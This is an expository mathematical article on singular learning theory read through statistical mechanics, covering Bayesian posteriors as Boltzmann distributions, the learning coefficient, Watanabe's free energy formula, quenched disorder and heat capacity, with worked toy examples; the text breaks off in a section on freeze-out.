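# Singular learning theory read as statistical mechanics

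## Bayesian learning, Boltzmann distributions and singular models

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes Bayesian learning in models where many different parameter settings make the same predictions. Neural networks are the best-known example. Sumio Watanabe founded the theory in the late 1990s. The theory's central formulas have the same form as those of statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk behaviour of matter (heat, magnetism, melting) from probabilities over microscopic states. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, a survey for physicists, Watanabe (2024) even writes that mathematically there is no need to distinguish the two. It is less clear how much physics carries over with the formulas. Physicists who study learning use other tools, such as the replica method for averaging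 over random data, and they often let the model grow with the data, whereas Watanabe holds the model fixed.

### Learning as an average over parameters

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p(x|w)$, one for each value of a parameter $w$. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $w$, and ten tosses produce a particular sequence containing seven heads. The likelihood of $w$ is the probability that the model assigns to the observed data given $w$, here $w^7(1-w)^3$. This likelihood peaks at $w = 0.7$, where it is about 0.0022.

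Bayesian learning does not settle on 0.7. It starts from a prior $\varphi(w)$, a distribution over parameters chosen before any data arrive (for the coin, say, uniform between 0 and 1). It multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the total probability is one. The result is the posterior:

$$p(w|X_1,\dots,X_n) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i|w), \qquad Z = \int \varphi(w)\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i|w)\,dw.$$

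Predictions then average over the posterior, which for this coin gives heads on the next toss a probability of 2/3.

The constant $Z$ is the marginal likelihood, the likelihood averaged over the prior, and statisticians use it to compare models. For the coin it is 1/1320, or about 0.00076. A model that assumes the coin is fair, with no free parameter, gives the same tosses a probability of 1/1024, about 0.00098. So the fair-coin model scores slightly higher, even though $w = 0.7$ fits the data more than twice as well as $w = 0.5$. The flexible model scores lower because much of its prior weight is on values of $w$, such as 0.1, that fit badly.

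One more quantity measures how wrong a parameter is. If the data come from a true distribution $q$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $q$ to the model at $w$ is

$$K(w) = \int q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x|w)}\,dx.$$

The divergence $K(w)$ is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. If the coin is fair, the parameter 0.7 has a divergence of about 0.087, so each further toss lowers its log-likelihood relative to the truth by that much on average. Write $L_n(w)$ for the average negative log-likelihood on the $n$ training examples and $L(w)$ for the same average over fresh data. Then $K(w)$ is the excess loss $L(w) - L(w_0)$, where $w_0$ is a parameter that minimizes $L$. This definition also works when no parameter reproduces $q$ exactly.

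### Energy, temperature and free energy

A glass of water has far too many molecules for anyone to track. Statistical mechanics therefore describes it by a probability distribution over states, a move that Wang, in *Inference and statistical physics*, picks out as the step that separates the subject from ordinary physics. At temperature $T$ a state $s$ with energy $E(s)$ has probability

$$p(s) = \frac{e^{-E(s)/T}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_s e^{-E(s)/T}.$$

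This is the Boltzmann distribution, in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. States with higher energy are less probable, and temperature sets how strongly energy affects the probability. Molecules locked in a crystal, for example, have less energy than molecules that tumble past one another. Close to $T = 0$, nearly all the probability is on the states of lowest energy. At high temperature, the states become almost equally likely, so the most numerous kind of state dominates.

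A toy system with one frozen state of energy 0 and a thousand liquid states of energy 5 each illustrates the trade-off between energy and entropy. The liquid states have a combined probability of about 4% at $T = 0.5$ and 87% at $T = 1$, although even at $T = 1$ each liquid state is far less likely than the frozen one.

Free energy puts cost and number on one scale. For a group of states it is $-T$ times the logarithm of the group's total weight, which comes to 0 for the frozen state and $5 - 6.9\,T$ for the liquid ones. The group with the lower free energy is the more probable, and the two cross near $T = 0.72$. For the whole system, $F = -T\log Z$. The trade holds in general too. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads, and for any distribution $r$ over the states,

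$$\text{average energy} - T \times \text{entropy} = F + T\cdot\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,p).$$

The KL divergence cannot be negative, so the left side reaches its minimum, $F$, when $r$ is the Boltzmann distribution $p$. Wang proves the same result with the signs reversed.

We can assign each parameter $w$ of a statistical model the energy $H(w) = nL_n(w)$, its total negative log-likelihood on the data. The likelihood is then $e^{-H(w)}$, and the posterior is proportional to $\varphi(w)e^{-H(w)}$. This is a Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1, with the states weighted by the prior. The marginal likelihood is its $Z$, and $-\log Z$ is its free energy, which is 7.19 for the coin with unknown bias and 6.93 for the fair one. Unlike in the glass of water, the energy function here is random, because it depends on random data. Watanabe therefore compares learning machines to spin glasses, which are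 models of magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths.

### Regular and singular models

As the tosses accumulate, the posterior for the coin becomes an ever narrower bell curve around one value. Classical statistics relies on this picture, which requires a regular model. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix is always positive definite. Any other model is singular. The Fisher information matrix measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as $w$ moves, and at a parameter that reproduces the truth it equals the matrix of second derivatives of $K$. If the matrix is positive definite there, $K$ curves upward in every direction, like a bowl.

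Neural networks fail both requirements. Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, study networks with a single layer of $k$ hidden units, which compute

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i \tanh(v_i\cdot x + b_i) + s.$$

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a bias $b_i$, applies the S-shaped function tanh and sends the result on with outgoing weight $a_i$. Swapping two units along with their weights and biases leaves the output unchanged. So does changing the sign of all of one unit's weights and its bias, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$. With ten hidden units, these operations yield $2^{10}\cdot 10!$, or about 3.7 billion, parameter vectors for one function. Interchangeable units are therefore enough to make the model singular by definition. On their own they cause little trouble, because the copies lie apart from one another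 and the loss can still curve upward in every direction around each one.

Redundant units are worse because they make the equally good parameters form a continuous line or surface. The loss is flat along it, and the Fisher matrix has a zero eigenvalue there. If $a_i = 0$, the unit contributes nothing, so its incoming weights and bias can take any values. If $v_i = 0$, the unit outputs a constant, and changing $s$ can offset any change in that constant. If two units share the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so one can grow while the other shrinks. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023) treats such cases as ways to remove a unit or merge it with another without changing the function. Bioli and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that, for networks with one layer of S-shaped units, the Fisher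 matrix is positive definite if and only if no unit is redundant.

As data accumulate, the posterior can gather around parameters with a redundant unit, even though redundancy takes an exact coincidence. These parameters have zero volume, and a random draw will never hit one. They matter when a network with fewer hidden units could already produce the true function. Bioli and colleagues show that a network without redundant units cannot compute the same function as a smaller one. Every parameter of the larger network that produces the true function must therefore have a redundant unit, and the posterior gathers around these parameters.

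A ReLU unit outputs its input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weight leaves the network's function unchanged. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, note that the Fisher matrix of a ReLU network is degenerate at every nontrivial setting of the weights. Other kinds of models are singular too. Watanabe (2006), in *Singularities in Learning Theory*, lists Gaussian mixtures, hidden Markov models, Bayesian networks and Boltzmann machines, and attributes their singularity to the fact that they all estimate hidden variables or hidden structure.

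### Counting good parameters by volume

Without a bowl, curvature no longer tells how tightly the data pin the parameters down. Volume still does. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability of all parameters with excess loss below $\varepsilon$. For analytic losses and smooth, positive priors it shrinks, as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, according to the law

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{m-1}.$$

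The exponent $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number known in algebraic geometry as the real log canonical threshold. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number between 1 and the number of parameters $d$. For the case $m = 1$, Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret $\lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed in specifying the parameter to halve an already small error.

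Two toy losses from Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrate $\lambda$ and $m$. For $K(w) = w^2$ on the interval from $-1$ to 1, the parameters with loss below $\varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$. With $d$ such coordinates, the interval becomes a ball of radius $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, whose volume scales as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. This is the regular case, with $\lambda = d/2$ and $m = 1$.

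For $K(a,b) = a^2b^2$ on the square from $-1$ to 1 in each direction, the loss vanishes on both axes, which cross at the origin. The condition $K < \varepsilon$ means $|ab| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Integrating over one quadrant and multiplying by four gives the area $4\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,(1 + \tfrac12\log 1/\varepsilon)$. The exponent is again 1/2, where a regular model with two parameters would have 1, and the logarithm makes $m = 2$. The difference in volume is large and grows as the tolerance tightens:

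| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Share of the square with $a^2+b^2<\varepsilon$ | Share with $a^2b^2<\varepsilon$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.79% | 33% | 42 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.0079% | 5.6% | about 710 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.000079% | 0.79% | about 10,000 |

A loss equivalent to $a^2b^2$ arises in a network with one hidden unit, $f(x) = a\tanh(bx)$, that learns from noisy data whose true function is zero. For Gaussian noise and bounded inputs, its excess loss lies between two constant multiples of $a^2b^2$, and constant factors change neither $\lambda$ nor $m$. The loss is minimized on the two axes because the unit outputs zero when either $a$ or $b$ is zero. If the true function is instead $a_0\tanh(b_0x)$ with both $a_0$ and $b_0$ nonzero, only two isolated parameters reproduce it. The loss grows quadratically in every direction around each of them, so $\lambda$ is 1. The same network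 therefore has different learning coefficients for different true functions. In a regular model $\lambda$ is always $d/2$, but in a singular model it depends on the model, the prior and the true function together.

Murfet and colleagues show that $\lambda = d'/2$ in the simplest singular models, where the loss is quadratic in $d'$ directions and flat in the rest. This makes $2\lambda$ a count of effective parameters, though in general it need not be a whole number. Watanabe works out a small neural network with three parameters and $K = (ab+c)^2 + a^2b^4$, for which $\lambda = 3/4$, compared with $3/2$ in a regular model of that size. For losses like this one, he uses Heisuke Hironaka's theorem on the resolution of singularities to find new coordinates in which $K$ is a product of powers, and the powers give $\lambda$ and $m$. The learning coefficient cannot exceed $d/2$ if the prior is positive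 at the best parameters. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, doesn't meet this condition because it vanishes at the singularities, and Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, notes that it makes $\lambda$ at least $d/2$.

### Watanabe's free energy formula

Volume matters because it determines the marginal likelihood. Write $F_n$ for the free energy $-\log Z$ after $n$ examples. Watanabe's theorem, in the form that his 2012 paper gives it, is

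$$F_n = nL_n(w_0) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1).$$

A rough argument shows where the terms come from. A parameter with excess loss $K$ falls behind the best one by about $nK$ in log-likelihood. When $nK$ is below 1, the data barely distinguish the two, and when it is much larger, the posterior gives the worse one almost no weight. So $Z$ is roughly the likelihood at $w_0$ times the prior volume of parameters with excess loss below $1/n$, which is $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\,V(1/n)$. Substituting the volume law and taking minus the logarithm gives the formula. The real proof is much harder because the training loss fluctuates randomly around its average, and those fluctuations need careful control near a singularity.

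The first term is the energy of the best parameter. It grows in proportion to $n$ and measures the best fit the model can achieve. The term $\lambda\log n$ is the penalty for not knowing that parameter in advance, and it is smaller for a model with more near-optimal parameters. The $\log\log n$ term subtracts a smaller amount from this penalty when $m$ is above 1. $O_p(1)$ is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability, which means that for any chosen level of confidence, some fixed bound holds at that level for all large $n$. With 10,000 examples, and ignoring the remainder, the penalty is about 2.4 for the loss $a^2b^2$ and 9.2 for a regular model with two parameters.

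In the regular case the penalty becomes $\frac{d}{2}\log n$, which is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between models. Murfet and colleagues point out that BIC would almost never select a deep network, and that this verdict rests on a mathematical error, since the derivation assumes a regular model. The size of the error can be enormous. For a million parameters and a million examples the BIC penalty is 6.9 per example, as much as a classifier loses by guessing at random among a thousand labels. (Strictly, both formulas describe a fixed model with ever more data, and a million examples for a million parameters is hardly that.)

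The theorem requires the parameters to lie in a bounded, closed region and the log-likelihood ratio to be an analytic function of them. The condition that matters most in practice, which Watanabe calls relatively finite variance, is that near the best parameters the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio is at most a constant times its mean. Watanabe shows that this holds whenever some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, and whenever the best parameter is unique and the mean log-likelihood ratio curves upward in every direction around it. The condition can fail when the model is singular and cannot represent the true distribution, and the free energy then follows a different law.

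## How energy, entropy, free energy and temperature translate

A Bayesian posterior is a Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1, with the negative log-likelihood as its energy. In his survey for physicists, Watanabe extends this match into a dictionary. His physical example is a spin glass with energy

$$H(w,J) = -\sum_{i,j} J_{ij}w_iw_j - \sum_i h_iw_i.$$

Each $w_i$ is a small magnet that points up or down, $J_{ij}$ is the random interaction strength between magnets $i$ and $j$, and $h_i$ is an outside field. In learning, the data take the place of the interactions.

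| Statistical mechanics | Bayesian learning |
|---|---|
| Random interactions $J$ | Random data $X_1,\dots,X_n$ |
| State $w$ | Parameter $w$ |
| Random Hamiltonian (energy function) | Negative log-likelihood $H(w) = nL_n(w)$ |
| Weight $\varphi(w)$ of a state | Prior $\varphi(w)$ |
| Equilibrium state | Posterior |
| Partition function $Z(\beta)$ | Marginal likelihood, at $\beta = 1$ |
| Free energy $F(\beta)$ | Negative log marginal likelihood, at $\beta = 1$ |

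The inverse temperature $\beta = 1/T$ is the power to which the likelihood is raised. Bayes' rule uses $\beta = 1$, and as $\beta$ goes to infinity the posterior concentrates on the maximum-likelihood parameters. The table omits mean energy and entropy, the two quantities that explain the penalty $\lambda\log n$.

### Mean energy and entropy of a posterior

Write $p_\beta(w) = \varphi(w)e^{-\beta H(w)}/Z(\beta)$ for the posterior at inverse temperature $\beta$, and $U$ for the average of $H$ over it. By definition, $\log(p_\beta/\varphi) = -\beta H - \log Z$. Averaging both sides over the posterior turns the left side into a KL divergence:

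$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,\varphi) = -\beta U - \log Z(\beta).$$

Since $F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z$, dividing by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$F = U - TS, \qquad S = -\mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,\varphi).$$

This is the textbook relation between free energy, energy and entropy, and it holds exactly for any model and any data set, however small. Entropy here compares the posterior with the prior. It is zero when the two coincide and becomes more negative as the data confine the posterior to a smaller share of the prior. The more familiar formula $-\int p\log p$ is a poor substitute because its value depends on the units of $w$.

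For the coin that landed heads seven times in ten, a uniform prior on the bias gives $U = 6.55$ and $S = -0.64$, so at $T = 1$ the free energy is $U - S = 6.55 + 0.64 = 7.19$. The fair-coin model has no parameter to fit, so its entropy is zero and its energy and free energy are both 6.93. Letting the bias vary lowers the mean energy by 0.38, but it also reduces the entropy by 0.64, so the fair-coin model has the lower free energy and is preferred.

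### Sorting parameters by their loss

The same split shows where $\lambda\log n$ comes from. Ignore the randomness of the data for a moment and replace $H(w)$ by its average, $nL(w_0) + nK(w)$. The constant $nL(w_0)$ adds equally to $U$ and $F$, which leaves the integral of $\varphi(w)e^{-n\beta K(w)}$. This integral depends on $w$ only through $K$, so we can sort the parameters by their excess loss. Let $v(t)\,dt$ be the prior probability of parameters whose excess loss lies between $t$ and $t + dt$. Then

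$$Z = \int_0^\infty v(t)\,e^{-n\beta t}\,dt.$$

Physicists call $v$ the density of states, and *Statistical inference for quantum singular models* (2024) points out that a partition function is always the Laplace transform of such a density. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) uses this relation to reduce an integral over many parameters to an integral over $t$ alone.

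Now suppose that the prior volume below $\varepsilon$ grows as $V(\varepsilon) = c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$. Its derivative is $v(t) = c\lambda t^{\lambda-1}$, and substituting $s = n\beta t$ gives

$$Z = c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\,(n\beta)^{-\lambda}, \qquad -\log Z = \lambda\log(n\beta) + \text{constant},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. A multiplicity $m$ above 1 multiplies $Z$ by a further factor $(\log n\beta)^{m-1}$, the source of the $\log\log n$ term.

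The posterior density of the excess loss is proportional to $t^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta t}$, whose mean is $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying this mean by $n$ gives a mean excess energy of $\lambda T$, which does not grow with $n$. The growing penalty $\lambda\log n$ must therefore come from the entropy. As $n$ grows, the posterior concentrates on a smaller part of the prior, and $\lambda$ sets how fast that part shrinks.

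The table illustrates this with the two toy losses from the previous section, using a uniform prior on the square $[-1, 1]^2$, $n = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 1$.

| Excess loss $K$ | $Z$ | $-\log Z$ | Mean excess energy | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2b^2$ (singular) | 0.0495 | 3.01 | 0.41 | −2.60 |
| $a^2+b^2$ (regular) | 0.0000785 | 9.45 | 1.00 | −8.45 |

The singular loss has a free energy lower by 6.45, and entropy accounts for 5.86 of that. An entropy of −2.60 is what a posterior would have if it spread evenly over about one thirteenth of the prior, whereas −8.45 corresponds to about one part in 4,700. With a hundred times as much data the mean energies hardly move, to 0.44 and 1.00, but the entropies fall to −4.53 and −13.06. (The singular energy is still short of $\lambda = 1/2$ because $m = 2$ adds a correction that fades only as $1/\log n$.)

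*On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference* (LaMont and Wiggins, 2017) compares a regular model to a single free particle in a box, which behaves the same way. The particle's kinetic energy is quadratic in each component of its momentum, so in $d$ dimensions the momenta with energy below $\varepsilon$ fill a ball whose volume grows as $\varepsilon^{d/2}$. Its free energy is a ground-state energy plus $\frac{d}{2\beta}\log(\beta/\beta_0)$, where $\beta_0$ depends on the particle's mass and the size of the box. A singular model has $2\lambda$ in place of $d$.

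The entropy term is also a code length, the length of the extra message needed to specify a parameter precisely enough for the data. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, relate it to a measure of simplicity that doesn't involve parameters. The Solomonoff distribution gives a string of bits the probability that a universal computer prints it when fed random bits, so strings with short programs are likely. Troiani and Murfet construct a fixed program that draws a parameter from the prior, refines its precision as it runs, and prints data sampled from the model. The probability that it prints a given data set is within a factor of $e^{\pi^2/6}$, about 5.2, of the marginal likelihood. The Solomonoff code length of the data is therefore at most the free energy plus a constant, and $\lambda\log n$ appears in that bound. The code length could be smaller, since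 some unrelated program might be shorter. The construction also needs a computable model whose outcome probabilities stay above a fixed positive number.

### Data as frozen disorder

Real data are random, so we have to decide how to average over them. Physicists face the same question with impure magnets, as *Lecture Notes on the Statistical Mechanics of Disordered Systems* (2017) explains. If the impurities have time to move and reach equilibrium along with the magnetic atoms, the disorder is annealed, and the partition function should sum over the positions of the impurities as well as the directions of the atoms' magnetic moments. If the impurities stay where they are, the disorder is quenched. Each piece of metal is then a different system with its own free energy, and the quantity to average is $\log Z$.

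A training set is quenched disorder, because it stays fixed while the parameter varies over the posterior. The annealed calculation averages $Z$ first and takes the logarithm afterwards. It is much easier, and *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) notes that it sometimes approximates the right answer well. Its free energy is never larger than the quenched one, because the logarithm is concave.

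For Bayesian learning at $\beta = 1$, the annealed average is useless as a measure of complexity. The marginal likelihood is a probability distribution over data sets, so it sums to 1. If we divide it by the probability $q(X_1)\cdots q(X_n)$ that the true distribution gives to the data, and average the ratio over data drawn from the true distribution, we get exactly 1 for any model and any $n$ (provided the true distribution gives some probability to every data set that the model allows). The annealed penalty is therefore $-\log 1 = 0$. The quenched penalty is the average of the negative logarithm of the ratio. It equals the KL divergence from the true distribution of data sets to the marginal likelihood, and it grows as $\lambda\log n$ if the model can represent the true distribution.

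Ten tosses of a fair coin show how this happens. For a model with unknown bias and a uniform prior, the ratio is 0.37 if five tosses are heads and 93 if all ten are. Ten heads occur once in 1,024 trials and five heads about once in four, but every possible number of heads contributes exactly 1/11 to the average ratio. In effect, the annealed average lets the tosses adjust to the bias, as mobile impurities adjust to the magnets. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio instead gives a penalty of 0.52.

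The "quenched approximation" in Balasubramanian (1997), *Statistical Inference, Occam's Razor and Statistical Mechanics on the Space of Probability Distributions*, is different from the quenched average. The paper writes the marginal likelihood as the partition function of a disordered system. Its approximation averages each parameter's energy over data before computing $Z$, whereas the quenched average is taken over $\log Z$ itself. The density of states above relies on the same approximation, which gives a penalty of 1.00 for the ten tosses. This penalty can never be less than the one from the quenched average, because $-\log Z$ is a concave function of the energies. In a regular model that contains the truth, the gap approaches $d/2$, which doesn't change the coefficient of $\log n$ but does matter for lower-order terms.

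In a large physical system, the free energy per particle of one sample is close to the average over samples. Likewise, when $n$ is large, the free energy per example, $F_n/n$, is close to its average over data sets. The total $F_n$ still varies widely, because $nL_n(w_0)$ differs between data sets by an amount of order $\sqrt n$, which eventually becomes much larger than the penalty $\lambda\log n$. We can still see the penalty when we compare two models that both contain the true distribution, because $nL_n(w_0)$ is the same for both and cancels in the difference.

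### Is the inverse temperature β or n?

The posterior weights each parameter by $e^{-\beta nL_n(w)}$. Both $\beta$ and $n$ multiply the loss, so either could serve as the inverse temperature. Watanabe holds $n$ fixed and varies $\beta$. Balasubramanian, followed by LaMont and Wiggins, keeps $\beta = 1$ and takes $L_n$ as the energy and $1/n$ as the temperature. Under this second convention, having few examples corresponds to a high temperature, and many parameters remain plausible, just as a hot system visits many states. As $n$ grows, the temperature falls and the posterior concentrates around the best parameters.

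If we replace $L_n$ by its population average $L$, the choice makes no difference, because $n$ and $\beta$ enter $Z$ only through their product. With real data the choice matters, because setting $\beta = 2$ squares the likelihood, which counts every example twice, while doubling $n$ adds new examples. Suppose each example is an unknown number $w_0$ plus noise of variance 1, and the prior is broad. After 100 examples, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its centre typically misses $w_0$ by about 0.1. Doubling $\beta$ reduces the standard deviation to 0.07 but doesn't move the centre. Adding a hundred new examples instead reduces both the standard deviation and the typical error to 0.07.

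The general case works in the same way. In his 2022 review, Watanabe writes the excess training loss as $K_n = K - \sqrt{K/n}\,\xi_n$, where $\xi_n(w)$ is random noise whose size does not grow with $n$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

$$n\beta K_n = n\beta K - \sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{n\beta K}\;\xi_n.$$

The signal depends only on the product $n\beta$. The noise has an extra factor of $\sqrt\beta$, so at a given $n\beta$, a posterior with fewer examples and a larger $\beta$ is noisier.

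The two choices also give different meanings to "mean energy". *Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (Plummer, 2025) shows that differentiating $-\log Z$ with respect to $\beta$ gives $U$, a training quantity that measures how well the posterior fits the data used to form it. Going from $n$ to $n+1$ examples at $\beta = 1$ instead raises $-\log Z$ by the negative log of the new example's posterior predictive probability, which is a test quantity. By Watanabe's expansions for large $n$, the average of $U$ at $\beta = 1$ is $nL(w_0) + \lambda - \nu$, while $n$ times the expected loss on a new example is $nL(w_0) + \lambda$. The difference $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, is half the summed posterior variance of the examples' log-likelihoods. In a regular model that contains the truth, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ both equal $d/2$, so the decrease in training loss from fitting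 noise exactly offsets the increase from the posterior's spread.

LaMont and Wiggins prefer $n$ because sample size already has a place in Bayesian statistics, whereas any $\beta$ other than 1 departs from Bayes' rule. They also want the energy to be a predictive loss. Because sample size changes in whole steps, they replace the derivative with a difference, which makes their energy the average loss on each example when the posterior uses only the others. As a result, their entropy, $n(U-F)$ with $F = -\frac{1}{n}\log Z$, no longer equals $-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\varphi)$ and is larger by about $\nu$ on average. They grant that $\beta$ is more convenient for computation, since it varies continuously and connects the Bayesian posterior to the maximum-likelihood estimate. With $\beta$, $F = U - TS$ also holds without correction.

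### Signs and factors

The definition of free energy varies between papers, and sometimes within one. Plummer uses $F = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(\beta)$, as the table above does, while Watanabe's 2022 review uses $-\log Z(\beta)$. The two generally agree only at $\beta = 1$. For the coin with seven heads in ten, $-\frac1\beta\log Z$ starts near 10, the average energy under the prior, when $\beta$ is close to zero. It falls to 7.19 at $\beta = 1$ and then towards 6.11, the energy of the best-fitting bias. In contrast, $-\log Z$ rises from zero to 7.19 at $\beta = 1$ and keeps growing without limit. The derivative of $-\log Z$ is the mean energy $U$, whereas the derivative of $-\frac1\beta\log Z$ is $S/\beta^2$. In the survey for physicists, Watanabe defines $F$ with the factor $1/\beta$ but later derives a formula from $F(0) = 0$, which is true only without that factor.

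Some physicists also drop the minus sign and call $\log Z$ the free entropy, which reverses inequalities. The annealed free energy is a lower bound, for example, but the annealed value in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) is an upper bound because the paper uses the free entropy.

Levine warns that the variational free energy is another quantity with a similar name. It is the value of $U - TS$ for a distribution other than the exact posterior, usually one simple enough to compute with. It is never below the true free energy, and in singular models the difference can grow with the amount of data. Watanabe notes that when the approximation treats groups of parameters as independent, the coefficient of $\log n$ changes, so one cannot simply substitute a variational free energy for $\lambda\log n$.

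### Where the physics stops

All the formulas above are theorems about integrals and require no physics. Their exponential form has a different origin in each field. In the textbook physics derivation, a small system exchanges energy with a much larger heat bath, and the total energy is conserved. The more energy the system takes, the fewer states are available to the bath, and counting those states gives the factor $e^{-E/T}$. In Bayesian learning, the probabilities of independent examples multiply, so the likelihood is the exponential of a sum of log probabilities.

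Jaynes (1957), in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, had already derived the Boltzmann distribution without a heat bath. He treated statistical mechanics as a form of inference, in which someone who knows only a system's average energy should assign the distribution with the largest entropy. On this view, the usual rules follow whether or not experiments agree with them. Similarly, the posterior is the distribution closest to the prior among all those with the same mean energy. But in learning from data, the mean energy isn't known in advance. Bayes' rule fixes the temperature, and the mean energy is then calculated from the posterior.

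Balasubramanian went the opposite way, from inference to physics, and interpreted the tradeoff between accuracy and simplicity as one between energy and entropy. His main expansion assumes a single peak with curvature in every direction, so it yields the regular penalty $\frac d2\log n$. He suggests integrating over flat directions separately. That works for a smooth flat set but not for one that crosses itself, such as the two axes where $a^2b^2=0$, whereas Watanabe's theory covers both.

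Several familiar parts of thermodynamics have no counterpart in singular learning theory. Two bodies in contact exchange energy until their temperatures match, but two models trained on the same data exchange nothing. A new example changes the energy function rather than adding energy to the system. LaMont and Wiggins also point out that the marginal likelihood is a probability, unlike a physical partition function. There are also no particles. Watanabe's theorem keeps the number of parameters fixed as the data grow, whereas a physicist adds magnets to a spin glass until its bulk properties settle. Watanabe suspects that networks with complex singularities may have no such thermodynamic limit.

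## The learning coefficient as a heat capacity

Heat capacity is one part of thermodynamics that carries over to learning. For a physical body, it is the energy gained per degree of temperature. In a posterior, raising $T$ weakens the influence of the data, so parameters that fit worse gain probability and the mean energy rises. In a singular model with many examples, the mean energy rises by $\lambda$ per unit of temperature, apart from a correction for the randomness of the data.

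### Equipartition

The equipartition theorem is a simple rule for heat capacities in classical physics. Suppose a coordinate $x$ adds a term $ax^2$ to the energy. Its Boltzmann weight $e^{-ax^2/T}$ is a bell curve with variance $T/2a$, so the mean of $ax^2$ is $T/2$ for every positive $a$. A stiff spring moves less than a soft one but stores the same thermal energy. The kinetic energy of a helium atom is quadratic in each of three velocity components, so the atom holds $3T/2$ on average and has a heat capacity of $3/2$.

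In a regular model with plenty of data, the excess energy near the best parameter is also a sum of $d$ quadratic terms, in suitable coordinates. The mean excess energy under the posterior is therefore $dT/2$, and the heat capacity is $d/2$. The heat capacity doesn't depend on how steeply the energy rises around the best parameter or on the number of examples.

For a singular model with $m = 1$, averaging the energy over data gave a mean excess energy of $\lambda T$. With $E_0 = nL(w_0)$ as the minimum energy, this means

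$$U = E_0 + \lambda T, \qquad C = \frac{dU}{dT} = \lambda.$$

The loss $K = w^4$ is the simplest case that departs from $T/2$. Parameters with loss below $\varepsilon$ form an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$ and the direction holds only $T/4$. Flatter directions hold less energy, and an exactly flat one holds none. The posterior does spread further along a flatter direction. With 10,000 examples, the excess energy reaches 1 at $w = 0.1$ for the quartic loss and at $w = 0.01$ for $w^2$. But a larger share of the wider interval lies close to the minimum energy. Among positions with excess energy below $T$, 56% have less than $T/10$ if the loss is quartic, compared with 32% if it is quadratic.

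When the losses $w_1^2$ and $w_2^4$ are added, their coefficients add too, so $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ has $\lambda = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the product $w_1^2w_2^4$ as an example for which $\lambda$ is only $1/4$. Setting either parameter to zero makes the loss zero, and the flatter factor alone determines the coefficient. The energy $\lambda T$ then belongs to the two parameters jointly rather than being divided equally between them.

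### Learning capacity

LaMont and Wiggins treat the number of examples as the inverse temperature, so their version of heat capacity describes what happens as data accumulate. With $F = -\frac1n\log Z$, they define

$$U = \frac{\partial (nF)}{\partial n}, \qquad C = -n^2\frac{\partial U}{\partial n} = -n^2\frac{\partial^2 (nF)}{\partial n^2},$$

and call $C$ the learning capacity. Since $U$ in this convention is the loss on left-out examples, $C$ measures how fast prediction improves with more data.

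On average, $nF$ grows as $nL(w_0) + \lambda\log n$, so $U$ approaches $L(w_0) + \lambda/n$ and $C$ approaches $\lambda$. (LaMont and Wiggins write the learning coefficient as $\gamma$, which is twice $\lambda$, so for them $C = \gamma/2$.) In a regular model, each parameter adds $1/(2n)$ to the loss per prediction, whatever its role in the model, just as each component of momentum adds $T/2$ to the thermal energy of a free particle.

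### Freeze-out

Equipartition often fails in real materials. For a gas of two-atom molecules, it predicts a heat capacity of $7/2$ per molecule, but nineteenth-century experiments found about $5/2$, and early twentieth-century experiments found that it falls to about $3/2$ at very low temperatures. Quantum mechanics explains the shortfall because it allows a molecule to rotate or vibrate only at certain energies. When $T$ is far below the gap between the two lowest energies of a motion, that motion holds almost no energy, and physicists call it frozen out.

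LaMont and Wiggins find a similar effect in learning when examples are scarce. Suppose the data are Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown mean in $d$ dimensions. The prior on the mean is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2/n_0$ in each direction, and the true mean is a draw from it. The prior is then worth $n_0$ examples, and

$$C = \frac{d}{2}\,\frac{1}{(1+n_0/n)^2}.$$

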